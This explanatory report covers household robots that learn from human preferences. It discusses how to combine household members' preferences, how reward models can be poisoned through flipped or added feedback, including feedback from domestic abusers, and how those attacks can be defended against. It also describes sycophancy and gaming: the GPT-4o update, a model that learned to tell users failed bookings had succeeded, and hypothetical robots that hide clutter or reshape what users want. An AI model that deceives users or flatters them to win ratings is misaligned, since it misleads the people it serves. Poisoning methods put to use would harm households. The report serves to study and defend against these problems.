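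Rewards that a robot has learned from comparisons are even harder to combine. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so a learned reward has no natural zero and the robot cannot use it to tell who is worse off. The size of the difference also depends on how consistently a person answers. If someone picks the morning over the evening nine times out of ten, the model assigns a reward difference of about 2.2, compared with about 0.4 for someone who picks it six times out of ten. The second person may care just as much but be tired or easily distracted. Adding up these rewards would give less weight to people who answer inconsistently, who may include young children and people with dementia.

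A household can alternate between options when a decision comes up every day. If the robot vacuums in the morning three days a week and in the evening the other four, Ana, Ben and Cal each average about 4.3. That is better for the worst-off member than any single time of day, as long as nobody minds the changing schedule.

### A few policies for many people

A manufacturer with robots in thousands of homes cannot satisfy everyone with one shared policy, but a separate policy for each person must be learned from very little feedback and takes a lot of work to check for safety. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, sorting people into a few groups and learning one representative reward function for each.

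The program first learns how the robot's actions change its state, using everyone's movement data but no ratings. It then alternates between assigning each person to the reward function that best explains which movements they labelled good or bad, and retraining each function mainly on the labels of the group assigned to it. Other people's labels keep a small influence, so that a small group's function isn't trained on too little data. Finally, the program trains one policy for each group.

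The researchers tested this on simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who differed in how much they valued qualities such as stability and saving energy. Each user labelled 50 or 100 short movements. With accurate labels, policies for three or five groups consistently gave better results than a single policy or individual ones. They did better on average satisfaction among all users, average satisfaction among the worst-off 30 percent, and the geometric mean, which multiplies everyone's scores together and so falls sharply if anyone's is close to zero. In Ana's household, the geometric mean would select the afternoon. The advantage of using groups mostly held up when the researchers altered 16 or 28 percent of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

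The researchers wrote the scoring formula, so these users all scored movements on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the simulation avoids the problem of comparing real people's scores. Grouping also doesn't settle a disagreement within one home. Ana could belong to a group that likes morning cleaning and Ben to one that prefers the evening, but they still share a vacuum cleaner. The method would work better for tasks the robot does for one person at a time, such as handing someone a cup, because the robot could switch policies depending on whom it was helping.

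### When a second person interrupts

Disagreements also arise in the middle of a task. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects four kinds of interruption: the object the robot needs is missing, someone is in the way or using the object, the object's state has changed (a door is closed, for instance), or a second person tries to command or talk to the robot. In the last case, the robot can ignore the second person, pause and talk to them, switch to the new person or task, or tell the original user and wait for instructions.

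The robot chooses its response based on the original user's preferences. The user picks a response to five example scenes of each kind and rates how urgent each one is. GPT-4o then summarises these choices and applies them to the new situation. The second person has no stored preferences, so their wishes matter only as far as the original user allows. In the researchers' example, the robot has to put an apple in a sink where someone is washing their hands. If the user is in a hurry, the researchers consider it best for the robot to tell that person to leave.

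The system correctly classified 87 percent of test cases, including ordinary scenes with no interruption, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o alone. On interruptions only, it scored 77 percent and GPT-4o alone scored 50 percent. People collected the test images by acting out the robot's point of view, and the researchers did not report how well the system predicted users' preferred responses. Letting users choose "ignore" for everything a second person says is also risky, because that person might be shouting at the robot to stop.

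An older system, demonstrated in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), gave other people more protection. A Baxter robot learned not to throw away one user's belongings, and when a new user told it to discard one, it refused and apologised. But when the new user claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away. A home robot would need better evidence of ownership than the most recent speaker's claim.

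Newer models handle such situations better but still have difficulty with them. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the company LUDO Robotics, had models control a simulated household robot for a week at a time. One set of episodes involved several people with different knowledge or competing wishes, such as housemates hiding a surprise gift from another. All the leading models did worst on this set. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 percent of these episodes, compared with 92 percent of those in the home of an older couple. Across six models, the average pass rate was 87 percent for remembering people's preferences and histories, but 66 percent for keeping track of what each person knew or believed. The residents were simulated, and each episode had one correct outcome, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a robot would settle a dispute in which both sides had a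 point.

### Whose preferences should count?

All these methods need a list of the people whose preferences matter. Most of the evidence on how households share control comes from smart lights, locks, thermostats and speakers, not robots. It suggests the person who sets up a device usually ends up controlling it. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call this person the "pilot" and the others "passengers". In their survey and interviews, smart homes reflected the pilot's values, which made the devices harder for passengers to use. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026) said that if he added a routine in one app, his wife couldn't change it.

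Formal permissions may not solve this. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, gave seven households an app that could restrict who used each device. After a month, only one household still had any restrictions on. Its members were roommates who had limited control of their bedroom lights, though none of them had ever tried to switch on someone else's. Most people said they trusted each other. But one woman had given her husband a child's level of access after he accidentally added some devices several times, and she never got round to adding the nanny. In another home, a mother-in-law used a smart speaker that bypassed the restrictions.

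Trust between housemates may work less well with a robot than with lights. The researchers chose households that got on well, and their participants did not consider lights sensitive enough to restrict. When a housemate turns off a lamp, the others are briefly annoyed but can see what happened, whereas a housemate who teaches the robot to throw away old newspapers may change what it does for months without the others knowing why.

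Robots should therefore distinguish between a one-time request and a lasting preference. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked 425 people what six kinds of people, from a spouse to a neighbour, should be allowed to do with smart devices. Nearly all would always let a spouse do everything except delete the device's records. They would also let other people control the lights and thermostat while those people were in the home. The researchers note that a babysitter who unlocks the front door from inside poses much less risk than one who sets it to unlock whenever anyone rings the bell. Similarly, a guest could ask a robot for a glass of water or tell it to vacuum somewhere else, but the robot should not conclude that the household wants this every day.

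Children need a different arrangement, because they may have poor judgement about what the robot should do but still have to live with it. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of energy use in Taiwanese families, notes that children often have the least control over smart homes, although earlier research found that they can influence a household's habits when given responsibility. Children also compete for control without permission. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) cites earlier interviews that described parents and children fighting over the music on a smart speaker, and siblings locking each other's accounts as a punishment. A parent could reasonably stop a six-year-old from retraining the robot, but the child's fear of it should still count when deciding how close it should come.

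Guests and workers have even less power. For *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) held focus groups and surveyed 386 American adults about smart devices in other people's homes. Some owners were unwilling to accommodate a visitor's discomfort, or expected the visitor to first raise a specific concern that the owner considered valid. A cleaner who depends on the owner for work may prefer not to raise one.

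In *Is it always watching?* (2025), about half the participants worried that a shared social robot would leak their data to other members of the household, and most had privacy or security concerns about a child using one. A robot might not protect these people's privacy by default. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten models used in robotics 8,707 artificial household scenes and asked them to choose the robot's next action. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, the models chose the wrong action about 80 percent of the time on average. An owner could not rely on such a robot to put a guest's privacy first, even after telling it to.

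Having bought the robot is a good reason for the owner to manage the account and decide who may teach it, but a much weaker reason to give the owner's comfort more weight than that of a partner or lodger who lives with the same noise.

People who never give feedback are the easiest to overlook. Suppose Ana has had a stroke and cannot rate the three times of day. Ben's and Cal's scores alone total 4 for the morning, 8 for the afternoon and 12 for the evening. The highest total, the worst-off rule and majority voting all select the evening, the one time that is worth nothing to Ana. Giving her a neutral score of 5 for every option doesn't help, because it raises all three totals equally. The robot needs evidence about what Ana wants, such as a carer's account of when she sleeps or her habit of leaving the room whenever the vacuum starts.

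## Malicious feedback and the poisoning of learned rewards

In preference poisoning, an attacker gives false feedback or alters existing feedback so that the robot learns what the attacker wants. The attacker could be someone who lives with the robot or a stranger who controls hundreds of accounts.

Suppose a robot that delivers laundry has to learn whether to wait outside a closed bedroom door or go in. Its household has answered 20 comparisons, and 14 of the answers favour waiting. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best when the reward for waiting exceeds the reward for going in by ln(14/6) = 0.85, which puts the probability that the household prefers waiting at 14/20 = 0.70. If an attacker reverses five of the 14 answers, only 9 of the 20 favour waiting, the difference in reward becomes ln(9/11) = −0.20, and the robot goes in. An attacker who could only add answers would need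 nine to get the same result, because each reversal removes an answer for waiting as well as adding one for going in.

Fleet learning makes this attack harder. If a manufacturer pools 20,000 comparisons in the same ratio, 14,000 favour waiting, and the attacker has to reverse more than 4,000. But the extra data protect only the situations they cover. Suppose just 20 of the 20,000 comparisons show a guest asleep behind the door, 14 of those favour waiting, and the robot learns this case separately. The attacker again needs to reverse only five comparisons, or 0.025 percent of the pooled data, and the change reaches every home.

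### Experiments with reversed comparisons

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how few answers an attacker needs to reverse. The attacker in the study can reverse up to a fixed number of answers but cannot choose which outcomes people compare. A real attacker might do this with malware on users' devices, with fake accounts or by paying the people who give the answers. A promotion attack tries to raise the learned reward of a chosen outcome, and a demotion attack tries to lower it. The researchers gave the attacker the hardest targets, which were promoting the outcome with the lowest reward and demoting the one with the highest.

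Researchers tried two classes of attack. The first estimates how reversing each preference answer would change the trained reward function, then picks the most useful reversals. The second reverses answers about outcomes that resemble the attacker's target. The second needs much less computation, and in several tests it worked at least as well as the first.

The attacker wants the target to outrank as many other outcomes as possible. A 50 percent success rate for a promotion attack therefore means roughly that the worst outcome now outranks half of the others. The table shows the best promotion attack in each setting.

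| Setting | Answers reversed | Success rate | Effect of the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated control | 10% | About 90% for one simulated body, just over 50% for two others | Helped with two of the three bodies |
| Image-based control | 5% | Nearly 50% | Limited |
| Product recommendation | 5% | 100% | Reduced success to about 60%, with 10% reversed |
| Language-model safety | 0.3% | 100% | None |

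The simulated bodies were an arm, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Demotion was usually easier than promotion, and reversing 1 percent of the answers was nearly always enough to demote the hopper's best movement. An attacker who didn't know the design of the neural network did about as well as one who did. The image-based tests used three Atari video games, where the reward function worked from pictures of the screen.

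The recommendation test used Amazon customers' ratings of home and kitchen products. The attack succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time when 1 percent of the comparisons were reversed. To succeed every time, the attacker had to reverse 10 percent of the comparisons if the reward function was a weighted sum of features, but only 5 percent if it was a neural network. Replacing a robot's list of features with a network, as Mehta and Losey did, may therefore make the robot easier to poison.

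The language-model test was the most lopsided. The dataset had about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers were, so 0.3 percent is roughly 90 comparisons. Many comparisons involved identical or similar answers, so reversing a few affected everything close to the target. The researchers then trained a language model on the poisoned rewards. The model originally gave the attacker's chosen answer less than 1 percent of the time. That rose to 93 percent when 1 percent of the comparisons were changed, and to 99 percent when 5 percent were. The researchers ran this test only once, on a model that is now many generations old.

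The reward functions stayed almost as accurate on other comparisons, so a manufacturer that checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. Wu and colleagues did not attack a household robot, and the comparisons for the simulated bodies came from the simulator's score, not from people.

The researchers also tried four existing defences. Two look for unusual answers and remove them before training. A third trains a model, removes the answers that fit it worst and trains again. The fourth, called ALIBI, adds randomness so that no single answer has much influence. ALIBI was generally the most effective against attacks on control and recommendation, although it did little to protect the simulated arm. In the language-model test, they left out one of the filters because it would have taken too long, and none of the other defences made a significant difference.

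The best protection may be to collect answers from more people. The full dataset behind the language-model test contains about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 people, so four malicious contributors could have corrupted nearly 6 percent of it. Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many people, putting each question to several of them and using the majority answer. A family has too few people to do this. In a home of four where everyone gives equal amounts of feedback, one malicious person supplies 25 percent of it, far more than any attacker controlled in these experiments.

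### How many false answers are enough?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a less powerful attacker, an ordinary user who can prompt a language model and rate its replies but cannot edit them. The user approved false replies and rejected true ones, and the researchers mixed these ratings with honest ones before retraining the model. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, a small model chose false financial news in 73 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 percent when all the ratings were honest.

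The attack's success depended much more on the number of false ratings than on their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while the honest ones were mostly about other things and did not counteract them. Similarly, thousands of honest answers about vacuuming and mugs would do nothing to correct five false answers about the sleeping guest's door.

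The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 ratings were false, the false claims appeared in only 16 percent of answers. But insecure code appeared in 60 percent of the model's solutions after just 200 false ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If that holds for household robots, it is worrying, because they can already do most of what an attacker might want, such as opening a door or moving faster.

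Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. For a learner that makes one decision at a time and stays close to a starting policy, they prove that the attacker never needs more than about

(λw² + 2nw) / 0.28

where n is the number of honest comparisons, w is the size of the reward weights that would produce the attacker's policy, and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. If λ and w are both 1, about 150 added comparisons are always enough to overcome 20 honest ones, and about 144,000 are enough to overcome 20,000.

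These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may need far fewer added answers. In the bedroom door example, nine were enough to change the robot's choice. The researchers also prove a minimum, but only for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without first learning a reward function. That minimum becomes meaningless when there is a lot of honest data, so the theory does not guarantee that a large fleet is safe. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the environment completely and can construct any comparisons the attack requires.

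In May 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, published a minimum for attackers who reverse answers. They studied DPO with simple policies that score each action by its features. In this setting, reversing an answer shifts the direction of training by a fixed amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. The attacker needs at least

(g − ε) / 2β

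reversals, where g measures how strongly the honest answers pull the policy away from the attacker's target, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and β is a setting that controls how much each comparison counts. If g is 10, ε is 0 and β is 0.5, the minimum is 10.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can work. An attack is harder when the comparisons differ from one another in many ways, because fewer reversals push in the same direction. To test their two attack methods, they took 50 real comparisons of written answers and set a target policy that seven particular reversals would reach. Both methods found all seven. After retraining, the policy was about 19 times further from the honest policy than from the attacker's target. Because the researchers chose a target they knew could be reached, the test does not show how often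 an attacker would find a successful attack in ordinary data.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for one method of updating language models. The number of users' preferences that an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. In a fleet with 100 times as many users, an attacker would need to control ten times as many preferences, though only a tenth of the previous share.

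### Attackers with access to the home

People in the home can poison a robot's feedback without using any of this mathematics. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* cites a survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, in which 51 percent had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of these, 37 percent said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner, or about 19 percent of everyone surveyed. The figures cover all kinds of technology, so they do not measure abuse through home devices alone, but they are high enough that manufacturers should plan for robots whose users include an abuser and a victim.

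A member of the household has the most opportunity to give a robot malicious feedback. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed 17 people who support victims of partner abuse and three who had experienced abuse themselves. They described 39 cases involving connected devices, including thermostats, lights, cameras and location trackers. Victims struggled to prove what was happening, and those who still lived with the abuser found the abuse almost impossible to stop.

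Abusers do not need technical skill to misuse home devices. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings asked people to explore how these devices could be used for abuse. Participants' expertise varied widely, but they all concentrated on non-technical methods. Giving a robot false feedback would be another such method, since an abuser may only need to press an approval button when the robot frightens someone else.

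These studies cover spying and harassment with existing devices, not poisoned rewards, but poisoning might be even harder to prove. When someone switches off the heating from a phone, the device can record the command, but a robot that has learned from false answers to enter a bedroom may do so weeks after the last one, when the abuser is at work. *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Brown, Harkin and Tanczer, 2025) reports that abusers have used connected devices for gaslighting, which means making victims doubt their own perceptions. A robot that seems to misbehave by itself would be well suited to this.

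A guest has less time and usually cannot change other people's answers. Nine false answers in an evening could still outweigh the 14 honest ones about the bedroom door, especially if the robot is new and has little other feedback. The false answers would have much less effect after a year of honest answers about the door.

A former partner who no longer has access to the building may still have an account. Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new tools for domestic abusers* reports that some abusers kept control of devices through phone apps after they had moved out. People who complained were often not taken seriously, and lawyers struggled to word restraining orders. If the former partner bought the robot, the person still living with it is only a user, and the former partner, as owner, may be able to change old answers and decide whose feedback counts.

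A group that controls many accounts, such as a company that wants robots to favour its own detergent, can attack a whole fleet without entering anyone's home. Changing a common behaviour would take thousands of reversals, so the group would do better to target situations that few honest users have commented on.

### Limiting the damage without finding the attacker

Some defences limit how much harm false feedback can do, whoever gives it. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study learning that continues while the attacker watches and adapts, as it would in a home. They calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the long-run average damage any such attacker can cause.

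A running average shows why such a limit can exist. Suppose a robot learns how far to stay from people by moving its estimate slightly towards each answer, and it accepts only answers between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Honest users want 1 metre on average. If an attacker gives 5 percent of the answers and always says 0.5, the estimate settles at around 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 metres. Changing the timing of the false answers cannot lower this average. But if the attacker gives half the answers, as one member of a couple might, the estimate falls to 0.75 metres.

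Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for averages and models that add up weighted features, including a simple reward model for written answers. In image tests with 1 to 5 percent of the data corrupted, none of the attacks they tried did more harm than the certified limit. They have not extended the method to deep neural networks, which control many of the newest robots.

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed a defence against the reversals they had studied in May (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*). Before training, the program calculates how much reversing each comparison would change the result. It then drops or gives less weight to those with the largest effect, without trying to guess which comparisons are false.

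The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30 percent of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on honest answers. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the largest effect, dropping them reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018, while giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064. The defence helped much less against the researchers' own targeted attack from May. A standard method that keeps the policy close to its starting point left a distance of 0.130, and also dropping comparisons reduced it only to 0.118.

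The defender also has to guess the most answers an attacker could reverse. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the program discards more honest answers than necessary. In tests with smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The defence would also work poorly in a single home. To guard against five reversals, the program would have to drop five of the household's 20 answers about the bedroom door. All 20 answer the same question and have the same effect, so the program could not tell which five to drop, and the false majority would usually remain.

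### Sincere preferences that look like attacks

A more basic problem with defences that remove unusual answers is that some people have unusual preferences. Someone who works nights may want the vacuum cleaner to run at 3 a.m., and a blind user may want the robot to announce itself loudly in every room. In a fleet's pooled data, both preferences could look like sabotage. Filtering them out would make the robot worse for the people whose needs are furthest from the average, and who have the most to gain from personalisation. Wu and colleagues point out that even a person who inspects the answers cannot reliably tell which are false, because there is no correct preference to check them against.

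Poisoned answers can also look ordinary. In the bedroom example, six honest answers already favoured going in, perhaps because someone wanted clean clothes before work. The five reversed answers look exactly like these, so no one can use the data to distinguish an attack from honest disagreement within the household.

A robot would do better to consider whom a preference affects than how rare it is. A user who wants their own tea served cold needs no one's approval. But if a user teaches the robot to enter someone else's bedroom, the robot should ask the person who sleeps there before it learns the behaviour. This would catch some attacks and some honest mistakes without penalising unusual tastes. It would not protect a victim who has to answer while the abuser is listening.

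Hard constraints still apply when every other check fails, but they mostly prevent injuries. A robot that slowly enters a bedroom at 3 a.m. could frighten someone every night without breaking a speed or distance limit.

### Identity checks, influence limits, logs and rollback

Identity checks let a robot record who gave each answer and ignore people who have no right to teach it. They would stop a guest from posing as a resident and lock out a former partner who no longer has an account. They are weaker against a current partner. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) explains that abusers often know the victim's passwords and the answers to security questions, sometimes because the victim shared them as a sign of trust or under threat. A manufacturer that pools data could accept feedback only from accounts linked to a robot it has sold. This would make fake accounts expensive,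 but stolen ones would still work.

The robot could also limit how much any one person's feedback counts. If it counted at most three of a guest's answers on a question, only three of the guest's nine false answers would count, and waiting would still lead by 14 to 9. The same rule would do little in a home with two people, where each supplies about half of the feedback. It could also discount feedback from someone who is home all day and has good reason to comment more often. In a fleet, the manufacturer could require answers from a minimum number of households before those answers change a shared policy. This would protect the policy for rare situations like the sleeping guest's, but the robots would learn about those situations more slowly.

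A log of each answer, who gave it and what it changed would help with the problem of proof that Stephenson and colleagues describe. The person in the bedroom could find out that the robot had not malfunctioned. But an abuser can also read the log, which might reveal when someone was at home and what they asked for. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* notes that people can use the history kept by shared services to monitor a partner. Turk and Hutchings conclude that both logging and access control need redesigning to protect against domestic abuse, and that the alternatives involve trade-offs. One option is to show all users the changes that affect them but keep each person's other requests private.

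Rollback undoes the learning. If the robot has recorded who gave each comparison, it can delete the five false answers and recalculate, which puts waiting back in the lead by 9 to 6. With a large neural network, the manufacturer would have to retrain without the suspect data. Each round of RECAP starts from the original model, so Physical Intelligence could leave a bad source out of the next round. The robots would keep the poisoned behaviour until that round was finished, unless the company restored an earlier version.

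An abuser could also use rollback to erase a victim's honest feedback. A robot could reduce this risk by telling everyone affected before it deletes anything and by letting any resident, not only the owner, pause its use of what it has learned about their own room.

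## ChatGPT's 2025 update and the risk of learning to please

Even honest feedback can mislead a robot. A user who glances into a tidy living room and approves is judging what they can see at that moment, so a robot that learns from such ratings may find ways to earn them without doing the job well. This happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had been trained partly on users' ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

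### The extra reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. A model first learns from examples of ideal answers, then writes answers of its own. OpenAI scores these using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

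The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided that flattery is good. The weights are made up because OpenAI's accounts do not give the real ones.

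OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

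### Why the checks did not stop the release

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and so had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

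The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

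### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model flatters users in 20 percent of its answers, and flattering answers earn one point more than the rest. If β is 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 40 percent, and if β is 2, it rises to 65 percent. A model that never flattered would have nothing to amplify. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

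People's preferences may favour agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

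In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models did not learn from live ratings by a product's users, so the result does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in OpenAI's case. But it suggests that a robot built on a language model could be sycophantic before its owner has rated anything.

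Personalisation can make the problem worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A home robot that keeps a written memory of its user's habits and opinions would work with similar information.

### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what happens when a language model learns from users who are easy to manipulate (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had other language models play the users and rate the answers, then retrained the model on those ratings over several rounds. They chose four situations where they expected trouble: therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions.

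The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these tests, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking test, the booking software always failed, but users could not see this. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

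The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to manipulate. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when just 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

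Two remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when these made up 75 percent of it. The examples improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some situations. In the booking test, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

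The users were simulated, and the models were small and are now several generations old. The researchers acknowledge that one of the situations was unrealistic, because users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience. But the result with 2 percent of users requires only that a few real people reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for models trained separately for each user, which many designers of home robots hope to build.

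### What real users reward

Meta has since tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn the heart emoji that people can attach to its messages. The version with the strongest training received 28 percent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. People often used a heart to end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished. A version with milder training received 9.7 percent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

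People may also prefer answers that make them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,405 people considered a personal conflict with the help of a sycophantic or a more critical AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

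In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users rated conversations more favorably than average when those conversations risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, for example when Claude confirmed a doubtful suspicion. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because most of them had not noticed it was false.

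### Three ways a robot could please without helping

A home robot could go wrong in the same ways, as three hypothetical examples show. In the first, a user recovering from a hip operation asks the robot whether they are doing their exercises correctly. They are not, but the robot flatters them because praise earns better ratings than criticism, and their hip heals more slowly as a result.

A robot could also hide a poor result. Suppose its owner rates it each evening on how the living room looks. Putting everything away properly takes an hour, but pushing the toys and unopened letters behind the sofa takes five minutes and looks just as good. The owner would rate the robot well and not notice the problem until a bill went unpaid.

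Finally, a robot could change what its user wants. An older man might enjoy cooking and want the robot only to chop and lift for him. Working around him is difficult, and the robot gets better results when it cooks alone. So it starts dinner a little earlier each day, until he loses the habit of cooking and is content to be served. His high ratings are now sincere, but he might have objected at the start if he had known how it would end.

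### How far the comparison with robots holds

Ratings of a chatbot's answer and of a tidied room both measure approval at one moment. A home robot can exploit this more easily in one respect, because it can learn the habits of the people rating it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A home robot may have learned that one user always checks the cupboards and another never does.

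However, a robot's work leaves physical evidence. The letters are still behind the sofa, and someone will eventually find them. This gives less protection to users who cannot bend down or see well, who may not find the letters for months and may also depend on the robot the most.

A single home also supplies few ratings. Only about 0.1 percent of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart. A robot that did 50 tasks a day and was rated that rarely would get about 18 ratings a year, probably too few to learn an elaborate trick. It could get more by asking, but fleet learning is the greater concern. If the users in 2 percent of 10,000 homes were easy to please, a shared model would have 200 such homes to learn from. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that it could learn to treat those homes differently.

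### Rating the result later

One remedy is to ask for the rating after the user has seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with two chatbots that gave shopping advice. A larger language model played the customers. It rated one chatbot's advice immediately, and the other's only after a simulation showed whether the product met the customer's needs. The second chatbot could not improve that outcome by exaggerating, so it had less reason to exaggerate. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots.

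| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings could not have told which one was misleading customers. The purchases were imaginary, though, and a robot's mistakes can take longer to notice than a missing feature on a television.

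A household robot could ask on Friday whether anyone had trouble finding things that week. The answer would reflect the missing letters as well as the tidy floor. But it would be harder to learn from, because the robot would have to work out which of its actions that week caused the trouble, and someone in the family may have misplaced the letters instead.

Checking the outcome avoids relying on satisfaction. Someone could open a few cupboards at random, or a separate program could compare where objects ended up with where they belong. Company staff who label a robot's attempts as successes would also need to see hidden spots, such as behind the sofa. These checks matter because high ratings can accompany poor results, as in the trial of talking robots for autistic children.

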